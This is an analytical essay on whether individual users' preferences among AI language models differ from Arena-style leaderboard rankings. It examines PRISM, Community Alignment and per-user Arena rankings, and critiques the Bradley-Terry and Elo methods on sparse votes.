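To find one person's best model, the most direct evidence is that person's own blind votes, on the kinds of request they actually make, with an option for no preference. Some Arena data do link votes to users, and *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) has used them to rank models separately for 115 people. The difficulty is the number of votes. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) cites proofs that accurate scores for $m$ options require at least on the order of $m$ comparisons, and that on the order of $m \log m$ random ones are enough. For the 427 models on Arena's text board, $m \log m$ is about 2,600, and for a shortlist of ten it is about 23. (The true numbers are some multiple of these, and depend on how close the models are.)

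A platform can reduce this burden if many people share a few kinds of taste. It can then group users with similar votes and learn one set of scores for each group, so that a new user needs only enough votes to show which group they belong to. Economists have studied the related problem of telling whether inconsistent choices come from error or from a mixture of preferences. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, finds that minimizing both the number of preferences and the number of choices they leave unexplained can recover the correct number of preferences.

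Asking people to rank three answers instead of two would help to find these groups. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that comparisons of two answers are not enough to identify hidden types of taste. MIT News reports that a team at MIT proved that two-way comparisons alone give no information about correlations between preferences, while three-way rankings from many people do. A platform could use these correlations to predict a person's opinion of models they haven't tried. If people who like model A usually like model C, a new user who votes for A a few times should probably try C next, even if C is far down the leaderboard.

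## Do people who rate the same models disagree enough to change the ranking?

People in different parts of the world have ranked the same models noticeably differently, and people who read the same two answers often disagree about which is better. It is much less clear how much their tastes differ. Two people can rank models differently because they ask about different things, because they want different things from an answer, or because at least one of them would have voted differently on another day.

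Each of these causes takes different data to detect. Suppose Ana prefers model A and Ben prefers model B. If Ana asks about law and Ben asks about recipes, they may have the same taste, which a researcher can check by showing them both the same prompts. A single vote by Ben for B on a shared prompt could be chance, so he needs to rate the models on several. As Saravanan, Salla and Kota's formula showed, researchers also need repeat votes on the same answers to tell a firm preference from a wavering one.

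### Rankings by region in PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings of 21 models from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The models date from 2023, but the dataset is still useful because it records who gave each rating. Participants first filled in a survey about their background, values and how they wanted an AI model to behave. They were then asked to hold six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial where they lived.

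Up to four models answered each opening prompt, in about 50 words or fewer. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. The participant then continued the conversation with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers at each turn.

Kirk and colleagues turned the opening scores into battles between models, treating a gap of up to 5 points as a tie. They then ranked the models by how much time a random walk among them would spend at each one, from most to least. The walk starts at any model. At each step, it picks a challenger at random and moves to it with a probability equal to the challenger's share of wins against the current model.

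Some models moved a long way in the ranking when the researchers counted only participants from one region. Llama 7b ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, and Mistral 7b ranked seven places higher in Africa, each a shift of a third of the whole ranking. Among participants in the US, PaLM 2 dropped four places. Rankings also varied by topic. Zephyr 7b did very well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those with no set topic, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

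Kirk and colleagues warn that topic and taste are hard to separate in these results. If men asked more questions about aliens, and GPT-4 knew little about aliens, men would give GPT-4 lower scores even if they had the same taste as women. The researchers reduced this problem by using only participants who had equal numbers of each kind of conversation. But people still chose their own subjects within each kind, and different groups chose different subjects. For example, participants from the US asked about abortion more often than those from any other region, and older people asked more about elections and travel.

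Chance probably also explains part of the regional differences. A random sample of 100 participants provides only about 14 battles for each pair of models, and in such samples almost any of the top ten could rank well. The study had about 900 participants across all the regions outside the UK and the US. The seven-place moves are also the largest among many combinations of model and region, so chance is more likely to have exaggerated them than the smaller moves.

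Even within one country, no model suited everyone. The most popular model among US participants received the highest score in only 45% of the opening turns in which it appeared. It usually competed against three other models, so chance alone would give about 25%. As with the 60-40 vote between two models, we can't tell from this figure alone whether different people consistently prefer different models.

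### When people read the same answers

A few PRISM participants typed the same prompt and received identical answers. In 40 such cases, the highest and lowest scores from different people were 35 points apart on average. In 44 other cases, one person received identical answers from two or more models, usually closely related versions such as Claude 2 and Claude 2.1. The scores that person gave differed by only 6 points on average, and the median difference was 1.

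People therefore seem to disagree with each other much more than with themselves. But many of the shared prompts were greetings. Eight people who typed "hello" and got the same one-line reply gave it scores ranging from 21 to 100, and such large differences are unlikely to reflect taste in greetings. Some people probably score more generously than others, which doesn't affect the order in which they rank models.

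Votes between two answers avoid this problem, and they show that agreement depends heavily on the material. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared the same 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers excluded one who often disagreed with the rest. In 63% of the disagreements among the other five, one person called a tie and the other picked a side. When two of them both picked a side, their average kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.68, which means they agreed about 84% of the time if each side wins equally often.

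Agreement was far lower in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), in which seven readers judged 60 pairs of texts. Two readers preferred the same text only 51.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Yet in two of the three comparisons between models, the one that reasons before writing won clearly more than half of the votes. Both results are possible because if readers each independently chose one model 60% of the time, two of them would agree on only 52% of their votes. Such votes can show which model is more popular, but they barely help predict the next reader's preference.

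### Answers that are too alike

People can show a difference in taste only if the answers they compare differ in that respect. One grieving person may want a reply that draws on their faith, while another wants purely secular advice. If every model gives secular advice, the two may vote the same way.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) investigated this by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had prepared three of the answers, two reflecting opposite values and one balanced. The fourth was the standard answer from Llama 3.3 70B. The main analysis used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from economic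 and physical security to self-expression.

In all five countries, people's choices covered every combination of these values. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the side of secular values and self-expression, compared with only 41% of people's scores.

Some of the spread among people must be noise, because each score is based on few choices. If the prompts were evenly divided, each person saw about seven per dimension. Someone who picked at random among the three prepared answers would typically score about 0.15 from the middle of the 0-to-1 scale, and so could seem to lean slightly toward one end. The main analysis also leaves out every choice of the standard Llama answer, so it does not show how many people were content with that answer.

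The finding about the models is better supported, and it shows a weakness in ordinary preference data. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from one model, at least one answer expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases, and at least one favoured security in only 30%. When they asked a model to write four answers that represented diverse values, these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

They also tested whether PRISM's answers varied enough for a model to learn these values from them. A judge model chose whichever answer was closer to a given value, and the researchers trained other models on its choices. Training on PRISM's original answers hardly increased how much the models expressed the value, but after training on deliberately varied answers to the same prompts, they beat their untrained versions in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The judge applied the same standard each time,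 so the difference must have come from the answers.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons made by 3,603 people. Two-thirds of the comparisons were in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare people's tastes on the same topics.

Agreement about today's models may therefore hide differences in what people want. But because the models are similar, someone choosing among them is less likely to prefer a lower-ranked one. If every model gives secular advice by default, a religious user may be unhappy with all of them, but that gives the user no reason to prefer the tenth-ranked model to the first. They would probably gain more by asking for the kind of answer they want, since the models can write it when asked.

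### Real users and simulated ones

In September 2025, 530 of PRISM's participants returned for *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which each talked to four versions of Meta's Llama without knowing which was which. The first was the ordinary model. The researchers had trained the second on everybody's PRISM ratings, and the third on the same ratings in a way that let it adapt to each participant. The fourth received a written description of the participant. People discussed four subjects with all four versions, then ranked the versions and rated each out of 100.

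| Version | Chosen for best first answer | Rating compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to adapt to each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everybody's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Adapting to the individual added only about 1.5 points to what the pooled ratings had achieved. The gain may have been small because the participants' tastes were mostly alike. But Kirk and colleagues point out that a model trained on pooled ratings can still learn what people who ask about a particular subject tend to like, so it may already have been partly personalised. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that PRISM's answers may also have been too similar to teach a model much about anyone's values.

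The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant, using that person's demographic details and their own descriptions of their values and of the AI behaviour they wanted. When these simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the four versions in the same overall order as the real people, but they identified a participant's favourite only 32% of the time. The published odds imply that always naming the most popular version would have been right about a third of the time, so the personal details gave no advantage. Simulated users that read the participant's actual conversations were right 40% of the time.

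The overall order could be right even though so many individual judgements were wrong, partly because some of the errors cancelled out. Simulated users who held their own conversations ranked the version listed first as best 45% of the time and the version listed last as best only 7% of the time. Because the researchers had shuffled the order, this bias helped each version about equally, but it still made the predictions for individuals less accurate.

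Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, simulated users with a formula. They collected answers from eight models to each of 10,402 open-ended prompts, then scored every answer with ten reward models, which are trained to predict what people will prefer. Each simulated user $i$ has a set of weights $w_{i,b}$ on these scores and likes answer $y$ to prompt $x$ by the amount

$$R_i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w_{i,b} \, RM_b(x,y).$$

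This is the same calculation as putting personal weights on a leaderboard's tests, so a dominated answer cannot be any simulated user's favourite. Dominance was evidently uncommon. In populations of 1,000 simulated users, a majority had the same favourite answer on only about half of the prompts. On about 60% of prompts, at least five of the eight answers were some user's favourite.

These figures are weak evidence about real people, because Zollo and colleagues chose how much the simulated users would disagree. They drew the weights at random, with a setting that controls how uneven the weights are. At one extreme, each user has the same preferences as one of the ten reward models, and at the other, all users want nearly the same thing. The simulated users also never contradict themselves, and they want only things that at least one of the reward models rewards. The amount of disagreement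 also depends on the method of simulation. When the researchers instead had a reward model score answers on behalf of 500 written personas, one answer won a majority on nearly 90% of prompts. Zollo and colleagues built their users to test methods of personalisation, for which a varied population is useful even if it is artificial, and they do not claim that the users closely resemble people.

### How often people contradict themselves

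The returning PRISM participants were sometimes inconsistent too. They ranked and rated the four versions after each set of conversations, and their top-ranked version was also their highest-rated only 69% of the time.

In a more direct test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to their own questions, then judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of the 75 pairs (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

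A person who had a favourite in every pair but chose it only 80% of the time would also repeat their choice 68% of the time. If that person prefers model A's answers to model B's on 60% of prompts, A will receive only 56% of their votes. A still comes first with many votes, but with only ten or twenty, B can easily finish ahead by luck. Rankings fitted to single Arena users have the same problem.

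Ten people are too few to establish a general rate, and both answers in each pair came from the same model, once with access to the person's stored memories and once without. Comparing the 68% with the 84% agreement between different people in the diffusion study also doesn't show that people agree with others more than with themselves, because the two studies used different answers and the 84% leaves out ties.

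In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM where one person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by 15 to 90 points. One participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

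These cases don't show how often people contradict themselves, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for their large gaps:

| Step | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Same person, very similar prompts and answers | 683 |
| Scores at least 15 points apart | 136 |
| Identical prompts | 135 |
| Identical answers | 65 |
| Same model | 44 |

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate how often people score identical answers inconsistently. They removed every pair with a smaller gap before checking which answers were identical, so the table doesn't include the number of identical pairs that people scored consistently, which a general rate would require. The 136 pairs are 20% of the 683, but in about half of those 136 the two answers were not identical, so the person may have had a reason to score them differently.

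The gaps between scores look much smaller for the identical answers in the original PRISM study, which Kirk and colleagues did not select by gap size. In three-quarters of those 44 cases (a different set from the other 44), the two scores were within about 6 points of each other. But people usually saw those answers together and could notice that they were the same.

Ghafouri and colleagues describe their cases as ratings from separate occasions, but some of the ratings may have been made on one screen, because PRISM showed two answers from the same model side by side after the opening turn. Several of their examples are follow-up messages, such as thanks for advice. A participant shown two identical answers might have felt obliged to prefer one.

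The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as content on which nobody would be likely to have a stable preference, mostly greetings and other routine exchanges. Random scores for greetings add noise to a ranking but have little to do with which model a person should use for work.

However, inconsistent ratings do not always average out. Ghafouri and colleagues also studied a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. These people were not comparing models, so the figures do not apply to leaderboards. But a leaderboard could shift in the same way if careless voters tended to favour a particular kind of answer.

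Community Alignment comes closest to the data needed to separate topic, taste and inconsistency, because it has shared prompts and many ratings per person. However, Zhang and colleagues do not list repeated ratings of the same answers among its features.

| Dataset | People | Ratings per person | Shared prompts | Real or simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 19 comparisons (median) | Only by coincidence | Real |
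| PRISM-X | 530 | About 16 conversations, ranked and rated | No | Real, with simulated counterparts |
| Community Alignment, survey | 15,000 | 20 choices | 60 | Real |
| Community Alignment, dataset | 3,603 | 67 comparisons (median) | 2,582 with at least 10 people each | Real |
| PersonalLLM | 1,000 in each test population | Scores for all eight answers to any prompt | All 10,402 | Simulated |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 87, of whom 10 repeated some ratings | About 9 comparisons | No | Real |

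## How far do individual users' rankings depart from the leaderboard?

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Garbacea, Wang and Tan ranked models separately for 115 Arena users and compared each user's ranking with the overall ranking. The average user's ranking was almost unrelated to the overall ranking under one scoring method, but agreed moderately with it under another that used the same votes. The average user had voted only about six times on each model, so even people with identical tastes would have had noticeably different rankings.

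### Separate rankings for 115 people

The votes come from a dataset released by LMSYS, the group behind Arena. Its *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) describes 33,000 conversations with 20 models, collected between April and June 2023. Each conversation has an anonymous voter ID, so researchers can group votes by person.

Most of the 13,383 users voted very little, averaging about 2.5 battles each. Garbacea and colleagues kept only the 115 users with at least 25 battles, less than 1% of the total. These users had each typed from 25 to 380 different queries, with an average of 59.

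The researchers scored the models twice for each user, from that user's votes alone. They used Elo with a step size of 32, and then a Bradley-Terry fit. They left out any model that the user had never judged, and calculated the rank correlation (Spearman's rho) between the user's ranking and the overall one:

| | Elo | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Median | 0.44 | 0.01 |
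| Standard deviation across users | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Lowest and highest | −0.32 and 0.90 | −0.55 and 0.75 |
| Users below 0.5 | 70% | 94% |
| Users with a statistically significant correlation | 43% | 10% |

When rankings were computed with Bradley-Terry, 66 of the 115 users (57%) had a correlation below 0.1 with the leaderboard. The mean correlation was within its margin of error of zero.

Garbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for most users. They suggest that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, and that Elo smooths them towards the average. If so, the Elo figure may understate how much people differ.

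### How much agreement could six battles show?

A user with 59 battles sees 118 answers, or about six from each of 20 models. Suppose the user would choose a certain model half of the time in the long run. Over six battles, the standard error of its win rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{6}} \approx 0.20,$$

so the model could easily win two battles or four instead of three.

How much this matters depends on how far apart the models really are. Assume that their true win rates for this user have a standard deviation of 0.16. The reliability of the measured win rates, meaning the share of their variation that reflects real differences, is then

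$$\frac{0.16^2}{0.16^2 + 0.20^2} \approx 0.38.$$

The overall ranking rests on thousands of battles per model, so nearly all the noise is in the user's ranking. This noise multiplies the true correlation by about 0.62, the square root of the reliability. Users whose true preferences matched the leaderboard exactly would therefore show an average correlation of about 0.6 with it, and only 0.38 with each other.

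The assumed 0.16 is roughly right for the models of that time. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) lists ratings for 20 models, from 1,227 for GPT-4 down to 826 for LLaMA-13B, with a standard deviation of about 110 points. This is equivalent to about 0.14 in win rate, which would lower the highest average correlation to 0.57. Ties raise the correlation because a half-win adds less noise than a win or a loss. If 30% of votes were ties, the correlation would go back up to about 0.63.

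The number of battles makes a much bigger difference:

| User's battles | Battles per model | Reliability | Expected correlation if the user agrees perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 59 | 5.9 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 380 | 38 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The 115 users averaged 59 battles each, but a few very active people raise that average, so most users had fewer. If every user agreed perfectly with the leaderboard, the expected average correlation would probably be nearer 0.55 than 0.6.

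The observed Elo correlation of 0.43 is not far below this. Dividing it by 0.55 or 0.6 gives an estimate of 0.7 to 0.8 for the correlation without noise. The true correlation could be higher, since Elo scores also depend on the order of the battles, which adds more noise. But if individual tastes spread a user's win rates more widely than 0.16, the votes are more reliable than this calculation assumes, and the true correlation is lower.

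Elo correlations were below 0.5 for 70% of users, but small samples could account for much of this. Among users who agreed perfectly with the leaderboard but had only 25 battles each, about 60% would fall below 0.5 by chance.

The spread of the correlations across users suggests some real differences between people. If everyone agreed, chance and the unequal numbers of battles would still produce a standard deviation of roughly 0.2. The standard deviation for Elo was 0.26, and a few users had negative correlations. But the gap between 0.2 and 0.26 is small, and the order of the battles could account for some of it.

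### Why the same votes gave 0.43 and 0.04

The two figures come from the same people and the same votes. If a user's Elo ranking resembles the leaderboard, the votes must contain some information about the leaderboard's order, so a method whose ranking shows almost no resemblance has lost that information. Garbacea and colleagues found that the gap between the two methods was far too large to be chance, and took this as a sign that the methods capture different signals. But when LMSYS compared the methods on a large sample of 130,000 votes, the two rankings were almost the same.

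The difference appears when votes are scarce. Suppose a user compares GPT-4 with other models nine times and it wins eight, while a mediocre model wins both of its two comparisons. In a Bradley-Terry fit, raising the mediocre model's strength always makes its two wins more probable, and it has no losses that would become less probable. Its estimated strength is therefore infinite, and it ranks above GPT-4.

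Elo is much less vulnerable to this. Every model starts with a rating of 1,000, and one battle moves that rating by about 16 points. Against opponents rated 1,000, the mediocre model would finish at about 1,031 and GPT-4 at about 1,090.

A unique, finite Bradley-Terry fit exists only if a chain of wins leads from every model to every other, according to *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022). This condition fails if any model never loses or never wins. The estimated chance of a win can then be exactly 0 or 1, as Butler points out in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*.

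Most of the 115 users probably had at least one model that won or lost every battle. If win rates are spread as assumed above and there are no ties, a model with six battles has about a 9% chance of winning all of them or losing all of them. With 20 models, about 85% of users would have at least one such model. The share would be lower with ties and higher for users with fewer than six battles per model.

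Software usually returns a ranking anyway. It improves the fit step by step and stops when further steps make little difference, so an infinite strength comes out as a large number that depends partly on the settings. In *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook*, eduagarcia asked why two copies of Arena's scores differed, and the Arena team attributed this to how soon the calculation had stopped. With 511,252 battles, this changed the leading models' scores by less than half a point, but for a user with 25 battles it could affect the order of the models.

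Elo's smoothing can't explain the 0.43 in the way that Garbacea and colleagues suggest. They calculated each user's Elo scores from that user's votes alone. The smoothing pulls all the models towards the same starting score, so it doesn't favour the leaderboard's order over any other.

Extreme values probably don't fully explain the 0.04. Strong models are more likely than weak ones to go undefeated, so even a very unstable fit should agree with the leaderboard to some extent. The code may have added another problem. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces Arena's code for the fit, which adds together separate tables for wins by the model on the left of the screen, wins by the model on the right, and ties. If a model is missing from any of these tables, the sum is blank and the code skips that model's battles.

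This causes no problems on the full leaderboard, where every model has many results of each kind. For a single user who had called any ties, the code would keep a model only if it had won, lost and tied at least once on each side of the screen. A model with six battles would need exactly one result of each kind. The unchanged code would often leave nothing to fit, so the researchers must have adapted it or used another version. They say they used Arena's public code but don't explain how they adapted it to single users, so it isn't clear whether missing results affected their rankings.

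### What the study can still support

The Bradley-Terry figures are not good evidence that the leaderboard misleads most users. Random rankings of about 13 models would have correlations with the leaderboard that average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.29, almost the same as the study found. A method that turns sparse votes into nearly random rankings would produce this result whatever the users preferred.

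The Elo result supports the weaker conclusion that users tended to agree with the overall order, and that many of them may also have departed from it in ways that can't be detected from six battles per model. The study doesn't identify these users. A user with a correlation of −0.3 might really prefer models that others dislike, or might have voted only 25 times and had an unusual run of results.

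A real difference could reflect a user's prompts as well as their taste, because each person wrote their own prompts and some asked about very different subjects.

Some of the "users" may have been more than one person. LMSYS does not explain how it assigned the IDs, but it counts Arena's voters by IP address in the same announcement. If the IDs also follow IP addresses, an office or a household could appear as one very active user. Several people's combined votes would probably resemble the leaderboard more closely than any one person's would.

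The results may not apply to current models either, since the models in the study differed far more in quality than today's leaders do. GPT-4 was about 400 points ahead of LLaMA-13B, while the ten leading text models in late November 2026 were within 26 points of each other. Those ten scores had a standard deviation of about 8 points, or 0.012 in win rate. For a user with average tastes, even a reliability of 0.38 on these models would take about 1,000 battles per model. Repeating the study with today's leaders could therefore show almost no correlation with the leaderboard even if every user agreed with it. A user with strong and unusual preferences would need fewer battles to show them.

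### Predicting a user's ranking from their prompts

Garbacea and colleagues also tried to predict each user's scores from 10 numbers describing the topics they asked about and 768 describing their writing style. Users differed clearly in both. One user asked mainly about history and government, while another covered more than 20 topics. Some wrote formal sentences and others typed fragments.

The researchers trained neural networks on 97 of the users and tested them on the other 18. For comparison, they gave every test user the average scores of the training users, much as a leaderboard would. They measured the average error in standard deviations:

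| Scores to predict | Error with average scores | Error with topics and style | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.688 | 0.450 | 35% |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.510 | 0.450 | 12% |

These reductions are probably overstated. The researchers chose the networks' designs by searching for the lowest error on the same 18 users, so the chosen designs may have done well partly by chance. That risk is considerable with 778 features and only 97 people to learn from. A fair estimate would have required testing the final networks on a third group of users.

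The 35% reduction is also surprisingly large, given that much of the variation in users' scores comes from chance in a handful of battles and can't be predicted from topics or style.

Part of the gain may not come from differences between users. The comparison used the mean score for each model, but the median gives a smaller average error when scores are skewed. The networks for Elo used a training rule that favours predictions near the median, so they could have beaten the comparison slightly even by giving every user the same prediction.

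If the Bradley-Terry scores had followed a bell curve, the error from using average scores would have been about 0.8 standard deviations. It was only 0.51, which could happen if a few scores were extreme and most were close to the average. But 18 users are too few to be sure, and the treatment of models that a user had never judged could have had a similar effect.

### A later test with the same voters

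Nobody appears to have published a replication of the ranking study or a reply to it. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, quotes the study's figures of 0.04 and 0.43 as evidence that rankings depend on who votes, but doesn't retest them.

Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, used the same dataset for a different purpose. They tried to predict which of two answers a particular person would choose. After removing ties, they kept 38 users with at least 25 votes to learn from, and set aside a fifth of each person's votes for testing. The methods had 25 votes from half of the users and 12 from the other half:

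| Method | Votes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Skywork V2, an existing scorer that knows nothing about the voter | 78.6% |
| One scorer trained on all the users' votes together | 79.2% |
| LoRe, the best of the earlier personalised methods | 79.8% |
| PerSPL, the new personalised method | 82.0% |

A scorer that had no information about the voters was right almost 80% of the time. That accuracy would be hard to achieve if most of these people had tastes as unrelated as the Bradley-Terry correlations seem to imply.

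Personalisation improved accuracy by at most 2.8 percentage points over a shared scorer trained on everyone's votes, or about 16 more correct predictions on 571 test votes. Some of this gain may come from the extra answers PerSPL was trained on, which the other methods didn't have, rather than from knowing the user. Several other personalised methods did no better than the shared scorer.

The test can't rule out important differences in taste. With so few votes, a method may fail to learn a user's real preference. Many of the 2023 battles also paired a strong model with a much weaker one, where nearly everyone would make the same choice. Xu and colleagues predicted votes on particular answers, so two users whose votes are equally predictable could still need different models for their different prompts.

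### Checks that would settle the matter

Three further checks on the 2023 votes would show how much of the disagreement is real. In the simplest, split-half agreement, a researcher divides each user's battles into two random halves, ranks the models from each half, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings. If a user's two rankings barely agree, their overall ranking can't agree closely with the leaderboard either.

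A half contains only half as many votes, so the researcher then estimates the reliability of the full set with the Spearman-Brown formula, in which $r$ is the correlation between the halves:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

*LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of people's preferences about adverts in models' answers, uses this method and averages the result over 100 random splits. For the Arena users, the same observed correlation of 0.43 would have very different meanings depending on the outcome:

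| Correlation between halves | Reliability of all the user's votes | Estimated true correlation with the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.0 |
| 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.7 |
| 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The assumptions used earlier roughly match the middle row. A researcher could determine which row is closest from the 2023 dataset alone.

The second check simulates users with identical tastes. It keeps each person's real list of battles but replaces every vote with a random one, drawn using the overall leaderboard's win probabilities. Running the original analysis on these votes shows what it would find if nobody differed from the average. If the Bradley-Terry correlation still came out near 0.04, the method alone would explain that result. If the Elo correlation came out at 0.6, most of the drop from 0.6 to 0.43 would be due to real differences in topics or tastes. This check needs no assumption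 about ties or about how far apart the models are for each user, and it could also expose faults in the code.

A researcher could also shuffle the real votes among the users, keeping each user's number of votes the same. Each shuffled "user" would then have a random mix of different people's votes. If the real users' rankings were no further from the leaderboard than the shuffled ones, the dataset would contain no sign of individual preferences.

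Neither kind of simulation would separate differences in users' tastes from differences in the topics they ask about. The researcher could try to separate them by simulating votes with different win probabilities for each kind of prompt. Any remaining difference between simulated and real users would be more likely to reflect taste.

The third check uses shrinkage, which pulls an uncertain estimate towards a safer value. A user's measured win rate for a model moves towards the average user's, and it moves further when the user has had fewer battles with that model. If $p$ is the user's measured win rate, $\bar p$ the average one, $n$ the number of battles and $\tau$ the standard deviation of true win rates between users, a simple version is

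$$\hat p = \bar p + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + 0.25/n}\,(p - \bar p).$$

If a model wins 50% of battles overall but five of one user's six battles, and $\tau$ is 0.1, its estimated win rate for that user is about 56%, well below the raw rate of 83%. If it had won 50 of 60 battles for that user, the estimate would be about 74%.

The researcher can estimate $\tau$ from all users together, even though no single user has enough votes. If $\tau$ were near zero, people would hardly differ, and every user's ranking would be close to the leaderboard. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) similarly estimates tastes across the population, using later Arena votes.

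Researchers can test shrunken rankings by checking whether they predict held-back votes better than the leaderboard alone does. If they do, the users' departures from the leaderboard are at least partly real. Researchers can't judge these rankings by how closely they match the leaderboard, because the method pulls them towards it.

A penalty that pulls the models towards equal strength avoids this circularity and keeps their scores finite. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks AI agents for data science, uses a Bradley-Terry fit of this general kind. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) instead adjusts the table of wins so that a unique fit always exists. If either change raised Garbacea and colleagues' Bradley-Terry correlation to about the level of their Elo correlation, that would confirm that the original fit had failed.

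## How much does a user lose by taking the leaderboard's first choice?

A user may lose little by taking the leaderboard's first choice, even when it is not the best model for them. Fradkin, Si and Zervas estimated this loss from Arena's votes in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. They found that about half of users would do better with a different model, but that the average gain from switching is small. Users would gain more by telling the leading model what kind of answers they like.

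### Estimating what voters like

Fradkin and colleagues used 128,317 English-language battles between 105 models, from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. They measured 13 features of each answer, such as its length, its tone and whether it contained tables, emoji or links. A language model also scored each answer from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy.

They then assumed that, apart from chance, user $i$ likes model $m$'s answer to prompt $p$ by the amount

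$$V_{ipm} = \sum_k b_{ipk}\,x_{pmk} + \sum_j c_{ipj}\,z_{mj} + \delta_m - a_{ip}\,L(s_{pm}).$$

The $x$'s are the features of the answer, and the $b$'s are how much this user likes each of them on this kind of prompt. The $z$'s are the model's benchmark score, its context window (how much text it can handle at once) and whether it reasons before answering. The $c$'s are how much this user likes each of those attributes, and $\delta_m$ covers whatever else people like or dislike about the model. $L(s)$ is how much the average user minds an accuracy score of $s$ instead of 10, and $a$ is the weight this user puts on accuracy.

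The chance that a user picks one answer over another follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with $V$, measured in logits, in place of the strength $\theta$. An answer that is 0.2 logits better for a user wins 55% of the time, and one that is 1 logit better wins 73%.

The average user cares about accuracy mainly as a way to avoid bad answers. If two answers have the same style and come from the same model, this user picks one that scores 7 for accuracy over one that scores 3 in 73% of cases, but picks one with a perfect score over a 7 in only 57%. The researchers estimate that 16% of users ignore judged accuracy and that a quarter give it at least 1.6 times the average weight.

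The 16% depends on an assumption that nobody prefers less accurate answers. When Fradkin and colleagues dropped this assumption, the model fitted the votes equally well but put 10% of users in the unlikely group that prefers less accurate answers. A version with three types of user fitted better. In that version, 35% of users had almost no interest in accuracy, 48% gave it about a fifth of the average weight, and 17% gave it more than five times the average. So users seem to differ widely in how much they care about accuracy, but we can't tell from the votes how many ignore it. The simulated win rates were similar in all these versions.

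Users also differ in the style they prefer. The average user picks an answer with a table over an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, but 42% of users would prefer the answer without the table. Users are split almost evenly on emoji.

Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, fitted a similar model to 85,257 Arena battles and also found that people mostly agree about capability and differ over style. But Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 9% of users prefer shorter answers, while Caoui's figures imply about 26% on an average prompt. Caoui's model has no measure of accuracy, which may explain part of the gap. Estimates of how common a taste is depend heavily on the model used.

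### One model for each user

To measure how much these differences matter, Fradkin and colleagues collected answers from ten models to 4,916 Arena prompts. They then simulated 1,000 users with tastes drawn at random from the estimated distribution. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average score across these users, so it represents the leaderboard's first choice.

Gemini was the best single model for 47% of the simulated users, followed by Grok 4 (16%), DeepSeek V3 (14%), GPT-4.1 (11%) and Qwen3 235B (10%). The other 53% of users would be at least slightly better off with a model other than Gemini. But if every user had their own best model, they would prefer its answers to Gemini's only 55% of the time. That is 11 wins and 9 losses over 20 prompts, compared with 10 each for two equally good models.

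That average includes the users who keep Gemini, for whom the win rate is 50% by definition, so the new model must win about 59% of the time for those who switch. Those users gain about 0.45 logits on average, compared with 0.24 for all users.

These figures assume that someone knows each user's tastes exactly. When a platform had to learn them from past votes, the gain was smaller:

| How the platform picks one model per user | Average gain (logits) | Win rate against Gemini |
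|---|---|---|
| Knows the user's tastes exactly | 0.24 | 55% |
| Learns them from 40 choices | 0.14 | 53% |
| Learns them from 10 choices | 0.05 | 51% |

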